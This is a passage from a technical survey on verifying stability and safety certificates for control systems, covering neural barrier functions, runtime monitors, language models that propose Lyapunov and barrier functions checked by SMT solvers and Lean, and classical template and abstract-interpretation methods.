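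These networks are *control barrier functions*, which leave the choice of controller open. They require only that, at every relevant state, some allowed control input satisfies the barrier condition. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far, so B is negative at unsafe states and the system must stay where B ≥ 0.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check the condition dB/dt + B ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0. It lets B fall while B is large but not when B reaches zero. Their networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The method has five steps:

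1. Divide the domain into *simplices*, which are triangles for two state variables and tetrahedra for three.
2. On each simplex, enclose every tanh between two straight lines. Carrying these lines through the network layer by layer gives one linear function that is never above B and another that is never below it.
3. Bound the slopes of B in the same way. The slopes contain products, which are not linear. But if p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so pq is at least p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀, which is linear in p and q. This step is called a *McCormick relaxation*.
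4. Enclose the law of motion between linear functions too, and combine all the bounds into a lower and an upper bound for the barrier condition.
5. If the lower bound is never negative on the simplex, the condition holds there. If the upper bound is negative at a state where B is certainly at least 0, that state is a real counterexample. Otherwise, split the simplex along its longest edge and repeat.

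A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so testing the lower bound at the corners is enough. Linear bounds also keep track of how terms depend on the same variable. For x − x with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, while linear bounds give exactly 0.

The method verified all six test networks, for systems with two to four state variables. The largest network had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons and took 145 seconds to verify. dReal verified only two of the six, in 635 and 1,820 seconds; the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the same two. dReal timed out on two others, including the largest, and could not be used on the remaining two. The new method is faster partly because it processes many simplices at once on a graphics card.

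The slowest of the six took 2,147 seconds and used more than three million regions, although its two hidden layers had only 64 neurons each. Vertovec and colleagues found that the most splitting happens where B or the barrier condition is close to zero. For a Lyapunov function, dV/dt is exactly zero at the origin, so faster bounds would not remove the gap there.

### ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps

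A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the borders, where the Lie derivative is undefined. These borders can invalidate a proof even though a random sample almost never lands on one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the system

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where the controller can choose any input u, and the candidate B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. The states with B ≥ 0 form a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. Along each of the four sides, some input keeps the system from leaving. At the top corner, (0, 1), the side to the right requires u ≤ −5 and the side to the left requires u ≥ 5. No input does both. In fact x₂ rises at a rate of 5 there whatever the input is, so the system leaves the diamond.

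Some verifiers avoid the problem by simply defining the slope of a ReLU at zero. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that the usual proof rule requires a continuous gradient, so it does not apply to these networks, whatever slope one chooses. One of the methods they criticise uses *mixed-integer programming*, which optimises an expression in which some variables must be whole numbers. If v lies between −M and M, the output z = max(v, 0) of a ReLU is equivalent to

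z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ Ma, z ≤ v + M(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces z = v, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. The difficulty is that k neurons give up to 2^k combinations of settings, and Vertovec and colleagues report that such methods scale poorly with network size.

Zhang and colleagues instead derived a condition that is exact at the borders too. Wherever B = 0, some allowed input must move the system into or along a neighbouring piece without decreasing B. Their program first uses linear bounds to find the boxes that B = 0 may cross. It then lists the pieces in those boxes and checks each piece and each place where several pieces meet.

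The condition requires only that a suitable input exist, so it can accept barriers that a check tied to one controller would reject. In an obstacle-avoidance problem, dReal found a state where the given controller made B fall at a rate of 1.30. With zero input, B would have risen slightly at that state, so the barrier was valid and only the controller needed to change.

Checking the places where pieces meet takes a lot of computation, since ten pieces that share a point have 1,023 possible combinations. Ren and colleagues proved a simpler exact condition for systems with a fixed controller. On each piece that contains a full-sized part of the boundary B = 0, B must not fall at any boundary state, including those on the edge of the piece. This covers the states where pieces meet from every side, so they need no separate check. Requiring only that B not fall is enough here because B has a nonzero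 slope at the boundary on each of these pieces. It was not enough for B = x³ in the previous section, because that function has zero slope at its boundary.

The algorithm starts from a state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds the boundary. It then moves between neighbouring pieces of the boundary until it has found them all, which works if the boundary is connected. On each piece, an optimiser searches for a state where B falls. Any such state refutes the certificate. If the optimiser finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal has to confirm the result, and a *delta-sat* answer leaves the question open.

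This division of labour avoids a weakness in the earlier method, which relied on an optimiser to show that no violation exists. On nonlinear problems, an optimiser can miss the worst state, so the method could accept an invalid certificate. Ren and colleagues decided all 24 of their test cases, verifying 17 certificates and refuting seven. The earlier method verified five of them, on the assumption that its optimiser had always found the worst state.

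The table shows the largest network that each group checked in its own experiments. Plus signs separate hidden layers.

| State variables | Zhang and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 + 512 neurons, 10 minutes | 96 + 96 neurons, 13 minutes |
| 3 | 64 + 64 neurons, 3.3 hours | 96 + 96 neurons, 5.5 hours |
| 4 | | 24 + 24 neurons, 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 32 + 32 + 32 neurons, 3.9 hours | 12 + 12 neurons, 8.6 hours |
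| 8 | 16 neurons, 35 seconds | |

The columns are not directly comparable because the systems differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues' six-variable system is a spacecraft with linearised equations, while Ren and colleagues' is nonlinear. In both sets of experiments, extra state variables made checking much slower. For networks with two layers of 64 neurons, Zhang and colleagues' check took 32 seconds with two variables and 3.3 hours with three.

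### Checking while the system runs

A running system visits only a tiny part of its state space, so most of the work in a full check concerns states it will never reach. With grid points 0.01 apart, checking a domain of six variables that each range from 0 to 1 takes about 10¹² points, while checking a path of length 1 takes about 100.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate while the system runs, and only in the region the system could soon reach. Their monitor observes the state every ε seconds. It computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within a short time, then checks the certificate's conditions throughout it. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe such as braking.

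If the fail-safe needs h seconds, the monitor has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead, because the check may take up to ε seconds and its result has to stay valid for another ε seconds, until the next result arrives. With an observation every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that needs 2 seconds, the monitor looks 2.2 seconds ahead.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that as long as the monitor gives no warning, the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for at least the next h seconds. The proof assumes that the calculated region contains every reachable state, that the checker is sound, that each check finishes within ε seconds, and that the first ε + h seconds were checked before the system started. The monitor does not need access to the controller, which can be an unverified neural network.

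This guarantee is much weaker than a proof for the whole domain. It covers only the next few seconds of one run, and it is useful only if the fail-safe works from wherever the system is. The monitor can also give false alarms, since the violation may lie in a part of the region that the system would not have entered. But the monitor can use a certificate that is valid in most of the domain, which a full check would reject because of a single bad state.

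## Language models that write Lyapunov and barrier functions

A short formula such as x² + y² − 4 is much easier to check than the 64-neuron barrier network that dReal failed to check. For a polynomial system, the formula's Lie derivative is a short polynomial, which Z3 can check exactly. A person or program can also rewrite a formula to simplify the check, or prove that a property of it holds over infinite space, which no finite number of boxes can cover.

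A neural network's weights are hard to reason about directly in a proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the proof for a system with a neural controller into two parts. In its example, a network steers a car in a crosswind, using the current sensor reading p and the previous one, q. The proof that the car never leaves the road needs one fact about the network, that its output is within 1.25 of q − 2p whenever p and q are between −3.25 and 3.25. A specialised solver checks that fact, and a proof assistant checks the rest of the proof.

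A formula has to be of the right kind, though. The system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y converges to the origin from every starting state, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function. The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² works. With s = x²/(1 + x²), which is at least 0 and below 1,

dV/dt = −2(s − sy + y²) = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)],

and this is negative everywhere except at the origin. A solver that only fills in the coefficients of a polynomial can never find this V, but a language model is free to write a logarithm.

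### Building problems backwards from their answers

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to translate a system's equations into a Lyapunov function. They wanted *global* functions, which meet the conditions everywhere and grow without limit away from the origin. They required only dV/dt ≤ 0, which keeps every trajectory bounded but does not guarantee that it converges.

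Training takes many solved examples, and no general method for solving these problems exists. Alfarano and colleagues therefore choose V first and build a system around it:

1. Choose V, for example x² + y⁴. Its gradient is (2x, 4y³).
2. Take the motion that runs straight downhill, (−2x, −4y³), and multiply each component by the square of a random function, here x² and 1. This gives (−2x³, −4y³).
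3. Add motion along the level sets of V, which leaves V unchanged. The direction (2y³, −x) qualifies, because 2x · 2y³ − 4y³ · x = 0.

The result is dx/dt = −2x³ + 2y³, dy/dt = −x − 4y³, with dV/dt = −4x⁴ − 16y⁶. If the method used only the downhill motion, the model could recover V by integrating the equations.

After training on a million polynomial systems with two to five variables, the model solved 99% of new ones at the first guess, but it may only have learned to reverse the way those systems were constructed. A better test used random systems for which a conventional solver had already found a Lyapunov function, and the model solved 73% of these when given 50 guesses. On another 1,500 systems that the standard tool SOSTOOLS can solve, it solved 54%. Adding 300 solver-made examples of a slightly easier problem to the training set raised this to 84%. Twenty-five master's students, each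 given half an hour for three such problems, solved seven of the 75.

On random polynomial systems with up to five variables, many of which probably have no Lyapunov function, the model found one for 10.1%, compared with 0.7% for a Python version of SOSTOOLS. It also found functions for 12.7% of random non-polynomial systems, but the evidence for these is weaker because Alfarano and colleagues checked them with a numerical search and with dReal inside a ball around the origin, which does not prove a global claim. The checks also miss some correct answers. With a ten-minute limit, the SMT check timed out on 17.4% of functions that were correct by construction, and with an hour it timed out on 5.9%.

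In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built problems backwards in the same way for *first integrals*, quantities such as energy that stay constant along every trajectory. A first integral is easier to check than a Lyapunov function because dV/dt only has to simplify to zero. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 63.7% of a hard set of two-variable systems within 70 guesses, while Mathematica solved 23.3%.

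### BarrierBench

General-purpose language models can attempt the same task without special training. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 safety problems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model has to write a controller as well as a barrier.

Their system first looks for a similar problem it has already solved and gives the model that solution as an example. The model then proposes a barrier. A quick test at 5,000 sampled states removes bad candidates, and SMT solvers check the rest. After a failure, the system gives the model the violated conditions and any counterexamples. The model adjusts the coefficients in its first two repairs and the structure of the formula in the next two. It then starts again with a new formula, up to five times.

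Some of the problems are very easy. In one, the system moves in discrete steps from (x, y) to (−0.01y, 0.01x), and the model proposed B = x² + y² − 0.5. Each step divides the distance from the origin by 100, so B never rises. The starting states have x up to 0.4 and y up to 0.55, so B is at most −0.0375 there. The unsafe states have x ≥ 0.45 and y ≥ 0.6, so B is at least 0.0625.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems with one prompt and no other help, and 90 with the full system. ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 were first candidates, so the retrieved examples explain only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from later attempts, and the full system allowed up to 24 of these. Taheri and colleagues did not compare the full system with 25 independent guesses, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed.

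The ten unsolved problems mostly mix trigonometric functions with exponentials. The solvers often timed out on such formulas, so the tool sometimes replaces these functions with Taylor polynomials, which introduces error. The cubic approximation to sin x, for example, gives 0.67 at x = 2, where the true value is 0.91. Unless the check also bounds this error, it proves a claim about the approximated dynamical system rather than the original one.

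### LLM2Cert: a solver first, then Lean

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact formulas and adds a second checker, the proof assistant Lean. Lean treats real numbers exactly, so a proof needs no tolerance or bounded domain and does not have to exclude a ball around the origin. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, supplies proved facts about functions such as cosine. However, a language model has to find the proof for Lean to check.

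LLM2Cert works as follows:

1. The language model gpt-5.6-sol proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller, as formulas with exact fractions. It adds a short note on why the conditions should hold.
2. Ordinary software turns the candidate into a list of proof obligations and freezes both.
3. The software tests the obligations at about 5,000 sampled states. If it finds violations, it sends up to five of them to the model, which proposes a new candidate.
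4. Each obligation goes to SMT solvers or to Lean. Polynomial ones go to the solvers by a fixed rule, and the model chooses for most others. An *unsat* answer settles the obligation, and *sat* sends a counterexample back to step 1. If the solvers time out after 30 seconds or return only *delta-sat*, the obligation goes to Lean.
5. For Lean, the model writes a proof of the frozen statement and may revise it for up to six rounds. An audit rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or relies on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones.

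The model can propose up to five candidates within 40 minutes.

Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions for each type of certificate imply stability or safety. This guards against a faulty proof rule, such as the one that accepted B = x³ for an unsafe system.

### An example with a cosine

One of their test problems is the system

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀,

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

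It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The control inputs u₀ and u₁ must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

LLM2Cert's barriers are positive on the safe side, so B has to rise wherever it is zero. That leads to four obligations:

- The inputs stay within their limits. They do, because 1 + x² ≥ 2|x|, so neither input exceeds ½ in size.
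- B ≥ 0 at every starting state. There x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.36, so B ≥ 0.64.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state. The nearest one is about 1.83 from the origin, where B is about −2.3.
- dB/dt > 0 wherever B = 0.

The solver cvc5 settled the first obligation and Z3 settled the next two. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal supports cosines, but it needs a bounded range for each variable, and the domain here is the whole plane. cvc5 accepted the query but timed out.

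The obstacle was partly how the software posed the query. B = 0 means x₁² + x₂² = 1, so both variables must lie between −1 and 1. Adding those bounds would have produced a mathematically equivalent query that dReal could attempt to solve.

Lean accepted a proof that is short enough to check by hand. Substituting the equations of motion into dB/dt = −2x₁ · dx₁/dt − 2x₂ · dx₂/dt gives

dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (−1.4 + 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

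On the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1:

- Both denominators are at most 2, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1.
- The product x₁x₂ is at most ½ in size and the bracket before it at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7.
- A cosine is never below −1, so the last term is at least 0.

Therefore dB/dt ≥ 1 − 0.7 = 3/10. The only fact about the cosine that the proof uses is its lower bound.

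The model's approach was right from the start, but its write-up had small errors. The model first wrote "B = 1 − …" where the software expected only the right-hand side. Its first Lean proof gave an incomplete name for the fact about cosines, its second applied the suggested replacement incorrectly, and its third passed.

### Results on 105 problems

Cao and colleagues collected 80 problems from earlier work, including 32 from BarrierBench. They dropped the other 68 BarrierBench problems, mostly because a controller could cancel the difficult terms or because some variables added no real difficulty. They then made 11 problems harder and wrote 14 new ones with five to ten variables.

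| Version of the system | From the literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The first row counts runs of the full system that succeeded without any feedback, so those runs had both checkers. This explains how a single proposal could beat versions that had feedback but only one checker. A certificate fails if any of its obligations is too hard for the checker, and on the new problems each checker alone nearly always faced at least one that was.

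The 81 verified certificates had 296 obligations. Solvers settled 253 of them and Lean the other 43. To compare the checkers on equal terms, Cao and colleagues gave each of them all 81 certificates, with 15 minutes per obligation:

| Certificates | SMT solvers alone | Lean alone |
|---|---|---|
| 41 for polynomial systems | 41, in 1.7 s on average | 30, in 512 s |
| 40 for other systems | 18, in 8.3 s | 34, in 638 s |

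The solvers verified 59 certificates, 58 of them with a limit of 30 seconds per obligation, so extra time hardly helped. Lean did better only on formulas with functions such as sines and exponentials, and mostly on the decrease condition. Letting the model choose the checker added little. Cao and colleagues estimate that trying the solvers first every time would have verified 80 of the 81 certificates and left 26 obligations for Lean instead of 43.

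Most of the results still depend on the solvers being correct, because LLM2Cert accepts their *unsat* answers without a proof that Lean could recheck.

### Repairing failed proofs

In 19 of the successful and unsuccessful runs together, the model repaired at least one failed Lean proof. The first proof had failed for 26 obligations in these runs. Cao and colleagues went back to those 26 failures and compared three kinds of feedback, with 15 minutes per obligation:

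| Feedback to the model | Proofs repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| only that the proof failed | 1 of 26 | 874 s |
| Lean's full error output | 17 of 26 | 491 s |
| type and place of the error, what remains to be proved, and matching facts from Mathlib | 21 of 26 | 407 s |

Asking again produced almost no gain here, whereas for ranking functions it had produced more than half of RAINFALL's gain from feedback. This is probably because many of these failures are wrong names and wrong syntax, as in the cosine example, and a model that gets a name wrong will probably do so again unless it is given the error message. The increase from 17 to 21 is less certain, because it is only four proofs and the selection favours the third method. The original runs used that method, and the comparison includes only runs in which it had repaired something.

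### The problems that remain unsolved

LLM2Cert verified eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench's system had failed to solve, though it also used a newer model. Across the whole collection, its success rate was highest on safety problems (45 of 54) and lowest on problems that required finding a region the dynamical system never leaves (7 of 13).

Of the 24 unsolved problems, six ended without a candidate that the software could read. The other 18 reached Lean, and 13 of those ran out of time. A check had confirmed in only three runs that the candidate violated another obligation. Most of these failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a certificate exists.

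For at least one problem, though, no certificate of the required kind exists. The system is dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x. It starts with x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, and every state with x > 0 is unsafe. The system never reaches an unsafe state, because neither variable can rise while both are at most zero. But B must be at least 0 at the origin, which is a starting state, and below 0 at unsafe states arbitrarily close to it. Since B is continuous, it must be exactly 0 at the origin, where the rule then requires dB/dt to be positive. But the system doesn't move at the origin, so dB/dt is 0 there. The rule is therefore sound but not complete, and no proposer can find a certificate for this problem.

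Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools, including FOSSIL 2.0, on the 51 systems that at least one of the five supports. LLM2Cert verified 40 of these systems. The five earlier tools together verified 19 by their own standards, and 11 of those passed a recheck against the exact conditions. LLM2Cert had not solved two of the 19. If both are among the 11, LLM2Cert missed certificates that exist, and using all six tools would cover 42 of the 51 systems. If not, the earlier tools may have proved only a weaker claim for at least one of the two.

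## Template solvers, abstract interpretation and what learning adds

A proposer can work without learning. Long before language models, researchers wrote programs that calculate certificates from a loop's text or a system's equations. This can take little work, as it does for the running example, which starts with x = 0 and y = 100 and on each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y.

Suppose the invariant has the form ax + by = c, where a, b and c are unknown numbers. The equation must hold on entry to the loop, so c = 100b. Each pass changes the left side by 3a − 5b, which must be zero, so 3a = 5b. Choosing b = 3 gives a = 5 and c = 300, so the invariant is 5x + 3y = 300. All other solutions are multiples of this one, including the useless equation 0 = 0.

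A *template* is a formula of fixed shape with unknown coefficients. This template reduced the search to solving two equations, without guesses or counterexamples. For the same program, UAutomizer produced an invariant with 21 cases because it searches differently.

### Running a program on sets of states

*Abstract interpretation* runs a program on sets of states, using only sets that are simple to describe. Michael Karr's version from 1976 uses sets defined by linear equations, such as points, lines and planes. On the running example, it starts with the point (0, 100). One pass through the loop leads to (3, 95), and the smallest set of this kind that contains both points is the line through them, 5x + 3y = 300. Another pass only moves points along this line, so the line is an inductive invariant. The method always stops, because every change raises the dimension of the set, which cannot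 exceed the number of variables.

In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs represented the possible values of a program's variables with linear inequalities joined by "and", which describe *polyhedra*. After one pass, the set of possible values is the part of the line between x = 0 and x = 3. It extends to x = 6 after two passes and to x = 9 after three. If y starts at a number the user types in, the set may grow forever. *Widening* forces the analysis to stop by dropping inequalities that keep changing. Here it drops the upper bound on x and keeps x ≥ 0 and the equation of the line, and one more pass confirms that these are inductive.

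Widening can also drop too much. Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma's 2003 paper *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving* gives a loop in which i starts at 1 and rises by one on each pass, while two other variables change. Cousot and Halbwachs's analysis misses the obvious invariant i ≥ 1.

Polyhedra also cannot express "or", because any polyhedron that contains two points contains every point between them. The certificate "x ≥ 0, and either y > 0 or x > y" includes the states (0, 1) and (0, −1) but excludes (0, 0), which lies halfway between them.

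### Farkas' lemma

Colón and colleagues avoid widening by solving for the coefficients of an inequality. A proof obligation covers infinitely many states, but *Farkas' lemma* reduces it to a search for a few numbers. If a set of linear inequalities has a solution, it implies another linear inequality exactly when multiplying the given inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them gives that inequality or one with a stronger constant. For example, adding three times −y ≥ 0 to 5x + 3y = 300 gives 5x ≥ 300, which is the main step in the exit check for the running program.

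One of their examples is a loop with two branches:

```
i = 2; j = 0
repeat forever:
    either i = i + 4
    or     i = i + 2; j = j + 1
```

The template is c₁i + c₂j + d ≤ 0. Entry requires 2c₁ + d ≤ 0. The first branch adds 4c₁ to the left side and the second adds 2c₁ + c₂, so the inequality is preserved if neither amount is positive. Farkas' lemma allows other ways to preserve it, but here they yield no new invariants. Every solution is a combination of j ≥ 0, i ≥ 2j + 2 and the trivial −1 ≤ 0. The method has therefore found every linear inequality that is inductive on its own.

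The main advantage of templates is that the method is complete within the chosen shape. If the constraints have no solution, no inductive invariant of that shape exists. The method fixes the number of inequalities and treats variables as real numbers, so the guarantee does not rule out an invariant that is inductive only because a variable is an integer.

The unknown inequality is an assumption of the preservation check, so the solver has to multiply the inequality's unknown coefficients by an unknown multiplier. Exact methods for solving such constraints take exponential time, and Colón and colleagues found that using more than one inequality at once was practical only for the smallest programs. *Scalable Linear Invariant Generation with Farkas Lemma* (2022) still describes scalability as the main bottleneck.

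Linear ranking functions are easier to find because the assumptions come from the loop and contain no unknowns. For the running program, let f = px + qy + r. If f ≥ 0 whenever y ≥ 1, then by Farkas' lemma f equals λ(y − 1) plus a non-negative constant for some λ ≥ 0, so p = 0 and q = λ. Each pass lowers f by 5q − 3p = 5q, so q = 1 and r = 0 work, which gives f = y.

All these conditions are linear in the unknowns, so a linear programming solver can handle them. Ben-Amram's *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* notes that this method takes polynomial time and that several researchers discovered it independently. The best-known version appears in Podelski and Rybalchenko's *A Complete Method for the Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2004). *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues, 2010) proves that this version succeeds on exactly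 the same loops as a method Sohn and Van Gelder published in 1991 for logic programs.

The linear program has no solution for the loop that replaces x with x − y and y with y + 1, although the two-phase function (−y, x) proves that this loop terminates. Success therefore depends heavily on the template, as Li and colleagues, who built RAINFALL, point out.

### Why UAutomizer listed 21 cases

UAutomizer starts from individual paths through the program instead of a template. It picks a sequence of statements that would violate the claim, and an SMT solver checks whether the program can execute it. If so, UAutomizer has found a bug. If not, it finds why the sequence is impossible and rules out every other sequence that is impossible for the same reason. When no sequences remain, UAutomizer has proved the claim.

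The reasons are *interpolants*. When the first part of a sequence contradicts the rest, an interpolant is a condition on the state between the two parts that follows from the first part and contradicts the second. In the running program, a sequence that makes 19 passes and then leaves the loop is impossible, because y is still 5. The condition y ≥ 1 is enough to show this. The corresponding conditions one, two and three passes earlier are y ≥ 6, y ≥ 11 and y ≥ 16.

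If the same interpolant appears before and after a pass, the pass preserves it, so it holds after any number of passes. Otherwise, the verifier may collect a separate condition for each pass. UAutomizer's invariant for this program fits that pattern, with 21 cases and the same number of arrivals at the loop head. One case is "x ≥ 48 and y ≥ 16", and one pass leads from it to another case, "x ≥ 51 and y ≥ 11".

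IC3, the hardware verification algorithm, works backwards from bad states. In the running program these are states with y ≤ 0 and x ≤ y, such as (0, 0). A pass from (−3, 5) leads to (0, 0), so a version of IC3 for numbers would try to rule out (−3, 5) and as many similar states as possible. It could rule out every state with x < 0, because x starts at 0 and never falls. Once x ≥ 0 is established, no pass can lead to a bad state, which gives the certificate "x ≥ 0, and either y > 0 or x > y".

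IC3 keeps a list of conditions, the k-th of which holds in every state the program can reach in at most k passes. When two neighbouring conditions become identical, that condition is inductive.

### A product that replaces 18 cases

Pinto and colleagues also give an example where a better shape made a large difference. Their program divides x by y, and its inner loop doubles two variables:

```
a = 1; b = y
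while r >= 2 * b:
    a = 2 * a
    b = 2 * b
```

The claim is that r ≥ 2·y·a at the start of each pass. UAutomizer produced an invariant with 18 cases for particular powers of two, such as "a = 4 and b = 4y". A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters proposed a·y = b. This holds on entry because a = 1 and b = y, and each pass doubles both sides. Together with the loop guard r ≥ 2b, this invariant implies the claim. Verification time fell from 214.28 to 5.39 seconds, including the model's response time.

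No linear equation links a, b and y, so linear templates and Karr's method miss this invariant. A template that includes the product a·y, such as c·(a·y) + d·b = 0, would find it. Each pass through the loop doubles the left side, so the equation stays true if it holds on entry, which requires c + d = 0. Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna developed a general method for solving such polynomial templates in *Non-linear Loop Invariant Generation using Gröbner Bases*.

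Someone still has to decide which products to include. The program has six variables, so a template with every term up to degree two has 28 coefficients, and one up to degree four has 210. The model helped by picking the one relevant product.

### Sums of squares

For systems over the real numbers, the usual template is a polynomial V with unknown coefficients. The solver must find coefficients that make V and −dV/dt positive everywhere except at the origin. Even checking whether a given polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard. The standard method therefore requires both polynomials to be *sums of squares*, a stronger condition that ensures they are never negative and that solvers can search for efficiently.

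Take the system dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y, with the template V = x² + py². Then

−dV/dt = 2x² − 8xy + 2py² = 2(x − 2y)² + (2p − 8)y².

This is a sum of squares for every p ≥ 4, and is positive away from the origin for every p > 4. In general, the solver arranges the coefficients in a matrix and requires it to have no negative eigenvalues. Finding such coefficients is a *semidefinite program*. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, describe semidefinite programming as the basis of a widely used way to find Lyapunov functions automatically.

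Barrier certificates need one more step, because dB/dt has to be negative only where B = 0. The solver can look for a polynomial λ such that −dB/dt − λB is a small positive constant plus a sum of squares. Where B = 0, the λ term vanishes and dB/dt must be negative. The term λB is a product of two unknowns, as with Farkas' lemma for invariants, so tools often fix λ in advance.

Sums of squares have three main limitations:

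- Some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, although the method finds none of that degree. For some classes of systems, they proved that raising the degree eventually helps.
- The matrices grow quickly. With ten variables and a −dV/dt of degree six, the matrix has 286 rows.
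- The solvers use rounded arithmetic, and Cao and colleagues note that rounding errors affect their results. The coefficients therefore still need an exact check.

### Where polynomials run out

A larger template does not always help. The earlier example dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y has no polynomial Lyapunov function for the whole plane because x can grow exponentially before it shrinks. From the state (1, k), the system reaches (e^(k−1)/k, 1) after time ln k. For k = 10, x rises from 1 to about 810.

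V must be lower at the second state than at the first. If V is a polynomial, its value at (1, k) grows only like a power of k, while its value at the second state grows exponentially, so for large k, V would rise along the trajectory. The logarithm in V = ln(1 + x²) + y² counteracts the exponential growth. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) uses the same growth to show that no quotient of two polynomials works either.

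The template fails here only because the claim covers the whole plane. With V = x² + y², dV/dt is −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative at every state with y < 1 except the origin. A quadratic template can therefore prove convergence from any state less than 1 unit from the origin. Restricting the region does not always help. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a degree-seven system that converges to the origin from every state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any region around the origin, however small.

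Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that polynomials are always enough for *homogeneous* systems, in which all terms have the same degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with the system

dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,

dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

The state circles the origin, and its distance r from the origin changes at the rate r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), where θ is its direction. It moves outwards near the x-axis and inwards near the y-axis, and over a full turn it gets closer. A Lyapunov function has to compensate for the outward stretches by depending strongly on direction. The function

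V = (x² + y²) · exp(−10xy/(x² + y²))

does this, with dV/dt = −2(x² + y²)V.

No polynomial can compensate enough for the back-and-forth motion. On Liu and Fitzsimmons's scale, this motion has strength 5/2. A polynomial of any degree can cancel less than 1 of this, and the condition dV/dt ≤ 0 allows at most another 1. A template solver limited to polynomials would therefore fail at every degree. One that allowed quotients of polynomials could succeed, because a quotient does work for this system.

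There is no general rule for how large a template must be. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide from a polynomial system's coefficients whether its equilibrium is stable, as Vladimir Arnold had conjectured. Korda proved the same for whether a system converges from every starting state, and *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) extends that result to homogeneous systems. As Ahmadi and Parrilo had observed, a solver can completely search the polynomials of any fixed degree. If one could calculate in advance a degree that was always sufficient, the solver could decide convergence. Korda's result on convergence rules out such a calculation, so someone has to choose the template by judgement or trial and error.

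### Letting a model choose the terms

In November 2026, Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, presented a system that leaves this choice to a language model and the arithmetic to a solver:

1. A model with two billion parameters reads the system's equations and proposes up to 50 sets of terms without coefficients, such as x₁exp(x₁), x₁ and x₂².
2. A solver fits the coefficients at up to 2,000 sampled states. V and dV/dt are both linear in the coefficients, so this is a convex problem, which has no misleading local optima. For the terms above, the result was ⅙x₁(exp(x₁) − 1) + x₂².
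3. A series of checks tests each candidate on the whole domain.
4. If every candidate fails, a local search adds, removes or swaps one term at a time.

Fu and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 solved examples with the coefficients removed, then added 820 examples that the local search had solved after the model failed. Training took 7.4 hours on one graphics card.

They also compared models that wrote complete formulas with models that chose only the terms. The tests used 600 generated systems and 109 published ones:

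| Proposer | Generated: complete formula | Generated: terms only | Published: complete formula | Published: terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 64 | 126 | 47 | 78 |
| model after first training stage | 153 | 297 | 73 | 85 |
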